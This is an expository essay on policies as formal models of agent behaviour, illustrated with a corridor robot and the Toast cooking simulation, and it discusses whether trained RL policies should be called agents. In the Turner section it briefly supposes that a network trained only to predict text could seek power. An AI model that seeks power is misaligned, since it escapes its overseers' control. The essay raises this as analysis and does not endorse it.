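# Policies as models of behaviour: what an agent does, how it does it, and whether it has a goal

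## What a policy is

In artificial intelligence, control engineering and decision theory, a policy is a function from situations to actions. For every situation an agent could meet, it gives the action the agent takes, or the probability of each action the agent might take. An agent is anything that acts, such as a robot, a chess program, an animal or a person. A simple thermostat's policy has two entries, heating on below the set temperature and heating off above it. A chess program's policy has an entry for every position the program could face, which is too many to write down.

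People routinely infer purpose from behaviour. Someone who sees a robot roll to the same office every morning will say it is trying to get there. Whether that is a fact about the robot or only a convenient description is an open question in agent foundations, the branch of theory that looks for mathematical definitions of agency, goals and beliefs. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey inviting mathematicians into the field, Levine (2026) asks what an agent's goals and beliefs are and how much of them an observer could recover from its behaviour. A policy is the fullest possible description of behaviour, since it covers situations that never come up as well as those that do. Watching an agent for longer will therefore not settle a question about its goals that its policy leaves open.

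### Environments, control problems and solutions

*Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997), a paper on how people and programs get through everyday tasks with so little computation, defines a policy in terms of its environment. An environment is a pair (S, A), where S is a set of states and A is a set of actions. Each action is a function that maps the present state to the next one. A policy is a function p: S → A. Together, a policy and an environment form a system that runs by itself. The policy assigns an action to the present state, the action produces a new state, and the cycle repeats.

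Goals are defined separately. A discrete control problem is an environment together with a goal G, a subset of the environment's states. A policy solves the problem if the run it generates eventually reaches a state in G. It solves the problem and halts if the run also stays in G after entering it. The formalism goes back to Horswill's 1995 paper about a robot that gave tours of a laboratory at MIT. *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* uses a stricter definition, under which a policy solves a problem, without further qualification, only if it succeeds from every starting state.

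Both papers use a robot in a corridor as their example. The robot can move up one office, move down one office or stay where it is, and a move off either end leaves it in place. With five offices, numbered 0 to 4, and the goal {3}, a policy picks one of three actions in each of five states, so there are 3⁵ = 243 policies. Exactly three of them solve the problem from every start. The robot must go up at office 0, because the other two actions leave it there for ever. It must also go up at 1 and 2, because staying makes no progress and going down starts a loop. It must go down at 4. Any of the three actions will do at 3, because the robot has already arrived.

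Two of the three do not halt. If the entry for office 3 is "up", the robot shuttles between 3 and 4, and if it is "down", between 3 and 2. The remaining one solves the problem and halts:

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | up | up | up | stay | down |
| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Steps to office 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the second row is the policy. The third row follows from the policy and the environment together, and the bottom row depends on the goal as well. The bottom row is what Horswill calls a progress function, a measure of distance to the goal that falls at every step until it reaches zero. An analyst can use it to prove quickly that the policy works, but the robot doesn't need to compute it.

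The same holds for the goal, {3}, which belongs to the control problem as the analyst has stated it. It appears nowhere in the row of actions, and the definition of "solves" doesn't require the agent to represent it. If the analyst changes the goal to {1}, the policy no longer solves the problem, even though the robot hasn't changed. The same five actions also solve the problem for some goals other than {3}. In Horswill's own example, the goal is office 0 and the policy is "always go down". This policy gives the same action everywhere and never tells the robot to stop, but it still solves the problem and halts because the corridor ends at office 0.

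According to Agre and Horswill, a policy models an agent's behaviour and leaves out the causal or computational process that produces it. It specifies "what an agent does in each state, not how it does it". They describe a policy as a theoretical construct that nobody should expect to find as a data structure or an algorithm in the agent's head. Many different programs could produce the corridor table. Levine similarly observes that two present-day AI systems can match in input-output behaviour while the internal workings of one are much easier for humans to understand.

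The restriction had a practical motive. Horswill wanted one vocabulary for robots that plan ahead and robots that react directly to what they sense. Policies provided it, because both kinds of robot end up doing something in each state. Agre and Horswill wanted to analyse an activity first and only then look for the simplest machinery that could carry it out, so they needed a notion of behaviour that didn't already include a mechanism.

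### Sensors, histories and chance

The corridor robot's policy takes the true state of the world as input, but real agents have only sensor readings. Horswill models this with a function T that maps each state of the world to a reading. The agent's rule then maps readings to actions.

This can severely limit what the robot achieves, even in a corridor. Suppose the robot can sense only whether it is at the lower end, at the upper end or somewhere in between. Offices 1, 2 and 3 now give the same reading, so the robot has to do the same thing in all three. Only one of the 27 possible rules from readings to actions gets the robot to office 3 from every start. Under that rule, the robot moves up at the lower end and in between, and down at the upper end, so it never stays at office 3 but moves back and forth between offices 3 and 4 forever.

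One bit of memory solves most of the problem. The bit records whether the robot has reached the upper end yet, and it starts as "no". The robot climbs until it reaches the upper end, sets the bit to "yes", steps down once and stays there. It may pass through office 3 on the way up, so it does not always halt under the strict definition, but it does end up in the right place. Horswill treats such memory as part of the environment, a register that the agent reads perfectly and can overwrite as part of each action. A policy is then still a function of states, with the register's contents included in the state.

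A policy can instead take the whole history as input, without a separate memory. A history is the sequence of observations and actions up to the present step. In the example, the reading "in between" leads to "up" after some histories and to "stay" after others, and a function of histories can express that directly.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a general definition of a policy for an agent that sees the state. A finite history s₀a₀s₁a₁…sₙ begins and ends with a state, and a policy π maps each finite history to a probability distribution over actions. The policy is deterministic if it always assigns all the probability to a single action, and Markovian if the distribution depends only on the last state in the history. The corridor table is both. Dropping the Markovian restriction allows many more policies.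 The first two moves in the corridor alone have 20 possible histories, 5 before the first move and 15 before the second, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, deterministic policies for those two moves.

Chance can also enter through the environment. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and π(a | h) for the probability that the policy gives to action a after history h. The probability of a whole history from the start s₀ is then a product:

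Pr(h | π, s₀) = π(a₀ | h₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | h₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

where hᵢ is the history up to step i. The π factors describe the agent and the P factors describe the world.

Once there are probabilities, "solves" no longer separates good policies from bad ones very well. A corridor robot that chooses uniformly at random among its three actions reaches office 3 with probability 1, so it passes a test of eventual arrival, as does the policy in the table. But from office 0 it needs 18 steps on average, while the table's policy needs 3.

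Cifuentes gives a five-state example that shows how much a policy contains beyond what anyone might see. The states run in a line from −2 to 2. The agent can only move left or right, a move sometimes fails and leaves it in place, and a step outward from either end leads back to 0. Two policies both keep the agent around 0. They agree at −1, 0 and 1 but differ at the two ends, where one heads back along the line and the other takes the shortcut. Under either policy, an agent that starts at 0 steps right to 1, then left to 0, then right again, and never reaches an end. Its record of behaviour, meaning the situations and actions somebody has observed, could run to a million steps without showing which policy it has. To find out, an observer would have to put the agent at one of the ends.

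### The same word in other hands

Decision theorists also use policies to give advice. The section on sequential decisions in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines a policy as what an agent "should do under all contingencies". In its first example, an agent hears a forecast (sunny, cloudy or rainy) and decides whether to take an umbrella. With three forecasts and two choices, there are 2³ = 8 policies, one of which is to take the umbrella only when the forecast is sunny. In a second example, the agent may get a report of a fire, decides whether to check for smoke, and then decides whether to call for help. This small problem has 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 policies, including always checking for smoke and never calling.

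Silly policies are still policies. What ranks them is a utility function, a function u that scores outcomes. The expected utility of a policy π adds up, over every course of events ω that is consistent with the policy, the score of ω times its probability:

E(u | π) = Σ u(ω) P(ω)

The utility function plays the same role here as the goal set G does in a control problem, and neither is part of the policy. So although the textbook recommends policies and Agre and Horswill describe them, both mean the same kind of function.

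Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In its standard definition, a policy is a mapping, or function, from perceived states to actions, comparable to a psychologist's list of stimulus–response rules. The reward, which defines the goal of the learning problem, is separate and comes to the agent from the environment. But the definition also allows a policy to be a simple lookup table or to involve extensive computation, such as a search. Strictly speaking, a function involves no computation; a program computes it, by looking up a stored answer or searching for one. So the word "policy" is already starting to mean the program that computes the function rather than the function itself.

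The word "policy" is often used for how an agent chooses its actions as well as for which actions it chooses. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) calls a pair of rules a policy: one picks an action from the agent's memory state, and the other updates the memory after each observation. Two different pairs can be behaviourally equivalent, so they count as two policies in that paper's usage but one in the functional usage. Agre and Horswill are also inconsistent. Their glossary defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, but then describes it as "the formalization of an agent's control structure". Control structure normally means the way a program organises its steps, which their own remark rules out. Their abstract also describes versions of one program, the simulated cook Toast, with "very different control structures" that implement "a common control structure".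 Since the formal definition and the remark agree, it seems fair to treat the glossary's phrase as loose wording.

Engineers often call a trained neural network itself "the policy", which can be ambiguous. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, contains a "policy network" that suggests promising moves and a tree search that explores them before the program plays. The network alone defines one function from positions to moves, and the network with the search defines another, so "AlphaZero's policy" could mean either.

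Sources also disagree about what the word "policy" implies. *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends "policy" for trained systems because it is neutral, whereas "agent" suggests that a system pursues goals before anyone has checked whether it does. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, an introduction for newcomers, calls the policy "essentially the agent's brain" and treats "The policy is trying to maximize reward" as ordinary usage. That sentence combines a claim about which actions the function assigns to which situations with a claim about what happens inside the program that computes the function. Anyone who had the whole function could check the first claim, but the function alone may not be enough to settle the second.

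## Policy, program and physical machine

Questions about the corridor robot can be about its record of behaviour, its policy, the program that computes the policy, or the running machine (the physical robot with its battery, processor and wheels). People easily attribute a property of one to another, for example when they call a policy slow.

| | In the corridor | Properties that belong to it |
|---|---|---|
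| Record of behaviour | "up" at offices 0, 1 and 2, then "stay" at 3 | its length, the situations it covers |
| Policy | one action for each of the five offices | whether it solves the control problem, expected performance |
| Program | a procedure that takes an office number and returns an action | number of steps, memory, length of the code |
| Running machine | a robot with a battery and a processor | energy use, wear, breakdown |

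The number of steps a program takes to run is a property of the program, but its running time in seconds also depends on the machine, since the same program finishes sooner on a faster processor.

Expected performance belongs to the policy once somebody has fixed an environment and a way of scoring outcomes. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on acting well with limited computing power, put this into an equation. They write l for a program, M for the machine that runs it, and Agent(l, M) for the function from histories of percepts to actions that the two implement together. A percept is whatever the agent senses at one instant. If effects(f, E) is the sequence of states that a function f produces in an environment E, and U is a utility function on such sequences, then the value of the program is

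V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))

The program and the machine affect the score only through the function they implement, so two very different designs that implement the same function get the same score under every U. The equation holds because, in this definition of an environment, an agent affects the world only through its actions. The formula therefore leaves out other effects, such as a robot draining its battery by calculating.

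### One function, many procedures

Mathematicians define a function as a set of ordered pairs, each an input and its output. Two functions are equal if they contain the same pairs. Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, illustrates this in *Behavior versus structure* with x + x and 2x. The first is computed by adding and the second by multiplying, but both give the pairs (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 4) and so on, so they define the same function.

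Dovetail's other example is a pair of sorting methods. Bubblesort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Quicksort picks an item, puts smaller items on one side of it and larger items on the other, and does the same within each side. Both produce the same output for every list of numbers, but bubblesort usually takes far more steps on a long, jumbled one. Running time and description length are properties of the algorithms, and a function has them only indirectly, for example through the length of the shortest program that computes it. There is no longest such program, because anyone can pad a program with useless steps.

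Even the sorting example depends on what counts as the output. Suppose the items are customers sorted by age, and two of them are 40. Bubblesort leaves those two in their original order, while common versions of quicksort may swap them. The methods then compute different functions on lists of customers, although they compute the same function on lists of ages.

It is much harder to say when two programs implement the same algorithm. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky places algorithms in a layer between programs and functions, and says that whether two programs are essentially the same is a subjective decision. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no precise equivalence relation captures this idea of sameness. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which can be written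 with division or with repeated subtraction. Reasonable people disagree about whether these are two algorithms or one. On a simple theoretical computer that writes each number as a row of strokes, the difference disappears because the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly.

Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance. One program can be turned into another through a chain of rewriting rules, each of which must preserve the function of every program, not just the one being rewritten. A chain's score is the complexity of its most complex rule, and the distance between the two programs is the lowest score of any chain connecting them. For every function, some programs that compute it are arbitrarily far apart, so two programs can be behaviourally equivalent and have very little else in common.

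Behavioural equivalence is easy to define because it ignores the procedure, but it can be hard to establish. There is no general method for deciding whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function, although with five offices anyone can check every case.

### Three programs for the corridor

Each of these programs takes the office number s and returns an action:

```
TABLE        return entry number s of [up, up, up, stay, down]

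COMPARISON   if s < 3, return up
             if s > 3, return down
             otherwise, return stay

SEARCH       if s = 3, return stay
             for length = 1, 2, 3, ...
               for each sequence of actions of that length
                 predict where the sequence leads from s
                 if it leads to 3, return its first action
```

The search program also contains a model of the corridor, which gives the next office for each office and action. Suppose it tries "up" before "stay" and "stay" before "down". From office 0 it rejects all three one-step sequences and all nine two-step sequences. The thirteenth sequence it tries is up, up, up, which works, so it returns "up". The results for all five offices are:

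| Office | Table | Comparison | Search | Sequences the search tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up | up | up | 13 |
| 1 | up | up | up | 4 |
| 2 | up | up | up | 1 |
| 3 | stay | stay | stay | 0 |
| 4 | down | down | down | 3 |

The three programs' actions match in every row, so the programs are behaviourally equivalent. They differ in what could count as a goal.

The table program contains five actions, and nothing in it marks office 3 as special. The entry for office 3 is "stay", but a reader who doesn't know what the actions do couldn't tell that the other entries lead there.

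In the comparison program, the number 3 works like the set temperature of a thermostat. The program has no information about what "up" does. The programmer knew that going up raises the office number and built that knowledge into the rule. The number seems to encode the goal, but an inspector who only looked for a 3 could easily miss the goal, because the programmer could have written "if s ≤ 2, return up" and "if s ≥ 4, return down" and got the same result without using a 3.

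The search program comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by having a goal. It predicts where each sequence of actions leads and returns an action because the predicted result is office 3. Here the 3 describes a future state rather than a threshold to compare the present state with. The program's policy is the same as the table's, so anyone who calls only the search program goal-directed has to base that on how it works.

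### From a record to a policy

Two mechanisms with the same whole policy act the same way on every input. Even though the search program plans, it cannot cope with an emergency that defeats the table, because the policy covers every situation the robot can meet and the two programs agree in all of them. If the policy involves chance, the two mechanisms give each action the same probability, so two robots that toss coins may still do different things on a given day.

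Knowing the mechanism helps an observer predict new behaviour, because many policies can fit the record of past behaviour, which is all the observer has. Suppose somebody watches the robot start at office 0, climb to office 3 and stay there. The record covers every office except office 4. Three policies fit it, one for each possible action at office 4, and only the policy that goes down from office 4 solves the problem from every start.

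An observer who opens the robot and finds the comparison program can predict "down" at office 4 without putting the robot there. An observer who finds the search program can make the same prediction, provided the program's model is right about office 4. If the model wrongly has "up" leading from office 4 to office 3, the robot will push against the end wall forever. An observer who finds a table must read the entry for office 4, because the other four entries carry no information about what the robot does there.

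Dovetail's *Behavior versus structure* makes the stronger claim that agent-like structure implies agent-like behaviour in general, whereas agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not generalise. The robot with the faulty model shows that the claim about structure needs a condition, because a planner copes with new situations only as far as its model is accurate and its search reaches far enough.

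In principle, an experimenter can work out an agent's whole policy by trying every sequence of percepts, as Russell and Norvig point out in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook. But there are infinitely many sequences unless their length is limited, and if the agent acts at random, the experimenter has to try each one many times.

An example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, which Buller discusses in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, shows how a short record can mislead. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 5 and returns each of them unchanged. Anyone would guess that it always returns its input. Given 6, however, it returns 126. It has been computing

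(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

and the long product is zero for the first five inputs. One more observation was enough to rule out the obvious policy.

Flanagan then supposes that the programmer reveals a slightly different formula, which ends in (2n − n) instead of n. Both formulas give the same output for every n, so no further input could have exposed the difference. Flanagan would accept both as explanations of what the computer does. Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about the states the computer passes through to reach its answer, and that at most one of them is true. This objection seems right if the question is how the computer works, but either formula is enough to predict its answers.

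### Related distinctions in other fields

Russell and Norvig call the policy the agent function, the procedure the agent program, and the device that runs it the architecture. In their simplest example, a vacuum cleaner moves between two squares, A and B, and senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It sucks if there is dirt and otherwise moves to the other square. The agent function takes the whole history of percepts as input, so its table has a row for every possible sequence. The agent program receives only the current percept and has to store anything else it needs. The vacuum cleaner's program needs nothing else and fits into three lines.

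The neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels of explanation for vision: computational, algorithmic and implementational. He describes the computational level as a mapping from one kind of information to another, which resembles a policy. This level also includes the reason for computing that mapping, as Varma (2014) explains in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*. In the corridor, the computational level would be the policy together with the control problem. Marr thought that studying only the brain's machinery also left out the reason. If researchers found a cell that responds only to a person's grandmother, they would still not know why it exists.

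The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn divides the levels into semantic, syntactic and physical. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, compares this scheme with Marr's and finds this kind of three-way division promising but misleading. At least the top levels of the two schemes differ. Pylyshyn's semantic level interprets the symbols inside a system, so the system can be described as drawing an inference or making a decision. The three corridor programs share a policy but differ at this level, because only the search program has symbols that stand for predicted offices.

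Pylyshyn also distinguishes weak from strong equivalence. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, which is the same as behavioural equivalence. In Buller's definition, strong equivalence also requires a one-to-one match between their intermediate states, with the same transitions between them. The corridor programs are weakly but not strongly equivalent. From office 0, the search program works through thirteen sequences, and the table program has no states to match them. Strongly equivalent programs can still have different code, since adding a comment to a program doesn't change the states it passes through.

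Even a program can leave open how something happens. Blass and colleagues describe a decision tree with 63 yes-or-no facts attached to its branching points. One version of the program reaches an answer by checking the six facts along a single path through the tree, while another checks all 63. If the notation treats the whole decision as one step, the two versions have exactly the same states and transitions, although one does far more work. Theorists who use this notation call them "behaviorally equivalent", a much stricter relation than having the same policy. Showing the number of checks requires describing the program in finer steps, so that each check changes the state.

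### Memory, time, learning and boundaries

An agent's memory can decide what it does. In an example from Russell and Norvig, a taxi could be in the same place at the same time but heading for a different destination. As in the corridor, the policy then needs either the history or the agent's memory as part of its input. Counting memory as part of the state, as Horswill does, makes programs harder to compare. If one program stores every percept and another stores a single bit, they may be behaviourally equivalent when compared on histories, but they have different sets of inputs once memory is part of the state.

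Two programs that choose the same moves can have different policies if one takes longer to respond. Russell and Subramanian define the agent function at every instant, and it gives a null action while the program is still working. Suppose the corridor robot's processor tests one sequence of actions per tick of a clock, and the robot stands still in the meantime. The table program takes one tick per move and gets from office 0 to office 3 in three ticks, while the search program takes 13 + 4 + 1 = 18 ticks. The two programs therefore have different policies if a policy specifies what the robot does at each tick, but the same policy if it specifies only which move comes next.

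In tournament chess, likewise, a program that searches every line of play to the end chooses the best move in each position but runs out of time and loses. Russell and Subramanian therefore distinguish computable functions, for which some program eventually gives the right output, from feasible ones, for which some program gives it in time on a particular machine.

Psychologists use response times to help distinguish between procedures that give the same answers. In a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, which Buller recounts, people saw a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds later they saw a single digit and said whether it had been on the list. They took longer when the list was longer, but the digit's position in the list made no difference. This suggests that people scan the whole list, even after they have found the digit. Their answers alone could not have shown this,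 because a scan that stops at the right digit gives the same answers. Buller also says the result warns us not to assume that the brain uses the most efficient procedure.

Timing evidence has limits. Buller argues that it can favour one procedure over another only if the states in the procedure correspond to types of brain state. Someone could also add delays to the corridor's table program so that it matched the search's timing, as well as its actions, at every office.

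Whether learning during use changes an agent's policy also depends on what the policy takes as input. Suppose a robot rewrites its table after every bad day. Its policy changes from day to day if it is a function of the office's present state, but a single function of the robot's entire history can describe its behaviour throughout, including how it responds to bad days. The history must contain everything that drives the changes. If an engineer replaces the table overnight for reasons the robot never observes, no single function of its history describes the robot's behaviour on both days.

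In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticize their field for treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop learning, and they want more work on agents that keep adapting. They also point out that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. A policy can't serve as that model because it leaves out how the agent learns.

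All of these cases depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency itself does too. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition involves a prior choice, which determines whether a thermostat meets it, and they call the four choices a reference frame.

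One example is a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. The agent's boundary could enclose the random number generator and the whole network, or only the network's last few layers. The choice changes the policy but not the hardware. The policy assigns probabilities to actions if the generator is inside the boundary, but may be deterministic if the generator is outside, since its numbers are then an input.

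Whether a policy counts as adaptive also depends on the frame. A fixed policy that gives different actions for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if adaptation means coming to respond differently to the same input.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which may be too strong, since they also suggest that some frames might predict or explain a system's behaviour better than others. And once someone has fixed the boundary, inputs and outputs, whether two programs have the same policy no longer depends on anyone's choice.

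### Should a trained policy be called an agent?

Alex Turner's *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* compares calling a trained policy an "agent" before anyone knows how it works to a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal". Reinforcement learning researchers were using the word "agent" by 1995, before deep learning, so the term doesn't reflect any discovery about what training puts inside a neural network.

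Turner, too, distinguishes a policy from the network behind it. A language model's network scores each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling procedure uses the scores to choose one. The same network can therefore have different policies under different sampling settings.

A trained policy might turn out to depend on planning. Turner's example is a program that searches three steps ahead for the outcome with the most diamonds. Turner would be happy to call that computation agentic, but only after someone had discovered that the policy works this way.

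Turner also considers whether reinforcement learning tends to produce such planning. Turner finds no strong evidence for this in the method's success with games and robots, in its ability to reinforce feats that no trainer could demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip, or in the fact that a policy's actions often shape its later training data. Turner does see some evidence in the fact that humans and other animals seem to learn in a similar way, and some humans pursue goals. Turner leans towards the view that reinforcement learning can tie abilities a network already has into the pursuit of goals. But avoiding reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee safety, because a network trained only to predict text could seek power too.

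A policy is only a function, so if anything here is an agent, it is the running system that senses, computes and acts. This doesn't weaken Turner's objection, because it is just as hasty to assume that the running system plans or has goals.

A review posted below Turner's essay agrees that there is a problem but argues that Turner overstates it and never defines "agent". The reviewer offers two definitions. An agent in the algorithmic sense learns models of its environment, uses them to plan towards a goal and carries out the plans. An agent in the axiomatic sense pursues a goal effectively in an unknown environment, so it must do well in a wide variety of environments. A trained policy may meet neither definition, for instance if it is useless outside the environment it was trained in. The whole learning algorithm, including the training, is a stronger candidate because it learns about its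 environment, produces the policy as its plan and carries out that plan when the policy runs. The reviewer concludes that the link between reinforcement learning and agency is more direct than Turner implies.

The algorithmic definition concerns the program, while the axiomatic one concerns only how well the system does in various environments. They can therefore give different results for the corridor programs. Under the algorithmic definition, the search program comes closer to being an agent than the other two, but it falls short because it was given its model instead of learning it. Under the axiomatic definition, either all three are agents or none is, since they act alike whenever they receive the same inputs.

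## A cooking program: several control structures for one task

Agre and Horswill wrote many versions of Toast, a program that simulates a short-order cook in a kitchen stocked with eggs, pans, batter and burners. The versions seemed similar to them, but the control structures were very different and each version needed its own proof of correctness. Agre and Horswill needed the notion of a policy to say exactly what the versions had in common, which was something looser than a shared policy.

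### Toast and its kitchen

Every object in the simulated kitchen has a type, and each type has its own states and operations. An action needs certain objects in certain states and changes only those objects. Mixing, for instance, takes a bowl, batter and a clean spoon, and leaves the batter mixed and the spoon dirty. Customers order a type of food, so an order for an egg doesn't specify which egg.

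On each tick of the simulator's clock, Toast runs this procedure:

```
choose a food already in preparation
look up the action that takes it to its next state
if the action needs tools, choose tools of the right types
if those tools are all clean, perform the action
otherwise, choose a dirty one and clean it
```

Agre and Horswill kept the procedure sketchy so that it would cover all the versions. For example, it leaves out how a new egg gets started. The program mostly does table lookups, and it stores no plan or model of the kitchen.

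In their sample run, Toast has to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table and then clean up. Here are a few of the steps:

| Tick | Action | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | break an egg into a bowl | the omelette comes first |
| 6 | start melting butter in a pan | |
| 7 | put bread in the toaster | the butter is still melting |
| 9 | put a knife on a plate | the toast isn't ready |
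| 13 | put butter on a knife | the toaster has popped |
| 15 | pour the omelette batter | the butter has melted |
| 20 | fold the omelette | pancake batter is half made |
| 91 | wash a pan | all the food is done |

At tick 7, Toast could do nothing more for the butter but could work on the bread, so it did. It hadn't predicted the wait, though anyone watching would probably say that the cook had planned to make toast while the butter melted.

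### One egg and no tools

To explain why such a simple procedure works, Agre and Horswill start with a much simpler kitchen and add the complications back one at a time. The first kitchen has one egg and no tools. The egg goes from fresh to broken, beaten, cooked and finally burnt, and at each point only one action moves it on. This kitchen is the corridor without the "down" action. The cook does nothing if the egg is in a goal state, and takes that one action if the goal lies ahead. If the egg has already passed the goal, as a burnt egg has, the problem has no solution. Agre and Horswill call anything whose states form a one-way chain like this a "material", and the same rule works for all materials.

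A tool has a ready state, such as "clean", and meets two conditions. The cook can always return it to that state without changing anything else, and every other action that involves the tool requires it to be ready. A whisk meets both conditions. A bowl of half-mixed batter is a harder case, because emptying it would also discard the batter. If every tool meets both conditions, a solution for the kitchen without tools also works for the kitchen with tools, as long as the cook cleans any dirty tool before using it.

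### From the simple kitchen to the full one

Agre and Horswill connect the two kitchens with a simple reduction. Let E′ be the full kitchen and E the simple one. A projection π maps each state of E′ to a state of E, usually by discarding details. It is a simple reduction if every action a in E has a corresponding action a′ in E′ such that

π ∘ a′ = a ∘ π

where the function on the right of each ∘ comes first. Acting in the full kitchen and then discarding the details must give the same result as discarding them and then acting in the simple kitchen.

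Suppose the full kitchen has two eggs, in the state (fresh, beaten), and π keeps only the first. Breaking the first egg gives (broken, beaten), which π maps to "broken". Applying π first gives "fresh", and breaking the egg then gives "broken" as well. The equation would fail if the cook could break the first egg only while the second was fresh, because the result would depend on the second egg's state, which π discards.

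According to their Lemma 3, if a policy p solves the simple problem, then the policy

p_π = A_π ∘ p ∘ π

solves the full one. Here A_π turns each simple action into the corresponding real one. In the state (fresh, beaten), π gives "fresh", p gives "break", and A_π gives "break the first egg". The new policy covers every state of the two-egg kitchen, although p only ever deals with one egg.

As printed, the lemma is too strong. Suppose the goal is to have both eggs cooked. Its projection is "the first egg is cooked", so a policy that cooks only the first egg solves the simple problem but leaves the second raw in the full kitchen. The lemma must also require the full goal to contain every state that π maps to a simple goal state. Toast avoids the problem because any cooked egg, including the first, fills an order for an egg.

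A simple reduction is also not enough when tools are added, because the simple action "beat" may correspond to two real actions, washing the whisk and then beating. Agre and Horswill therefore use a more general form of reduction from Horswill's 1995 paper, in which a whole policy can stand in for one simple action.

### Which egg?

The recipe for the simple kitchen refers to "the-egg", "the-pan" and "the-whisk". A binding is a projection that selects a real object for each of these names, say egg 2, pan 0 and the only whisk. A binding map gives the binding for each state of the kitchen.

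If the cook always works on the leftmost unfinished egg, it finishes each egg before moving on, because that egg stays leftmost among the unfinished ones until it is cooked. The cook needs no memory to do this. If it may instead pick any uncooked egg at each step, it could start egg after egg and finish none.

People can pick out an egg just by looking at it, but while cooking they also have to look at the whisk and the pan, and then find the same egg again. Toast uses the state of the kitchen to keep track. In the original version, an egg belonged to a cooking task if it had been broken. Later versions treated eggs on the counter or in the frying pan as in use, and eggs in the refrigerator as idle.

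Agre and Horswill's formula for the first convention contradicts their description of it. The formula selects "the unique egg in s that is in an unbroken state", but a kitchen with a dozen fresh eggs has no unique unbroken egg. Even if only one were left, the formula would stop selecting it once the cook broke it. The description agrees with the first line of the algorithm, which chooses a food already in preparation, so the formula is almost certainly missing a "not". It should also exclude cooked eggs, because otherwise a finished egg still in the kitchen would match as well as the next one being prepared.

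### Two eggs at once

A cook with two orders can switch between them. An interleaving is a rule that determines from the current state which of two policies chooses the next action. Agre and Horswill prove that if each policy solves its own problem and halts, the interleaving solves both problems, provided that the two bindings share no objects and the interleaving is fair, meaning that from any state both policies get a turn within a finite number of steps. The proof works because each egg changes only when its own policy acts, so it goes through the same states as it would alone, with pauses.

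The pauses do no harm because an egg in this model stays as it is until the cook acts on it. A real egg would burn if a fair cook left it frying for an hour, and Agre and Horswill acknowledge that the assumption isn't trivial.

In one version, the cook has two workspaces, each with its own egg and tools, and turns from one to the other. The state is (s₀, s₁, d), where s₀ and s₁ are the states of the workspaces and d is 0 or 1, depending on which one the cook faces. The binding map selects the workspace in front:

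M_D(s₀, s₁, d) = s_d

One policy cooks whatever egg is in front, and the other turns the cook round. Proposition 4 states that any fair interleaving of these two policies cooks both eggs. For example, the cook could turn whenever the egg in front is further along than the other one:

| Step | Facing | Egg 0 | Egg 1 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fresh | fresh | break |
| 2 | 0 | broken | fresh | turn |
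| 3 | 1 | broken | fresh | break |
| 4 | 1 | broken | broken | beat |
| 5 | 1 | broken | beaten | turn |
| 6 | 0 | broken | beaten | beat |
| 7 | 0 | beaten | beaten | heat |
| 8 | 0 | cooked | beaten | turn |
| 9 | 1 | cooked | beaten | heat |

The cooking policy is the same as for a single egg and doesn't refer to a second one, but the rule for turning compares both eggs. A cook who could see only the workspace in front of them couldn't follow that rule, because steps 2 and 6 look the same from there but require different actions. That cook would have to finish one egg before turning or rely on memory.

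The definition of fairness is also too strict. Once both eggs are cooked, the cooking policy does nothing. If the rule picks that policy, the state stays the same and the cook never turns again, and if the rule always picks turning, the cooking policy never runs. No rule based only on the state can be fair from then on, so the proposition should require fairness only until both eggs are cooked. The choice must still depend only on the state, because a cook with a memorised routine of "cook, turn, turn" would keep running both policies and never cook the second egg.

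### What the versions share

Suppose an egg is broken, whisk A is dirty and whisk B is clean. A version of Toast that always uses whisk A will wash it. A version that binds the first clean whisk will pick up whisk B and beat the egg. The two versions act differently in the same state, so they have different policies over the full kitchen and are not behaviourally equivalent. The sample run looks like the second version, because the program takes a fresh pan for each dish and washes nothing until tick 91, although it turns the omelette and both pancakes with the same spatula.

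The state and location conventions also lead to different policies. A fresh egg on the counter counts as an egg to cook under the location convention, but as idle under the state convention. The reverse is true of a broken egg in the refrigerator.

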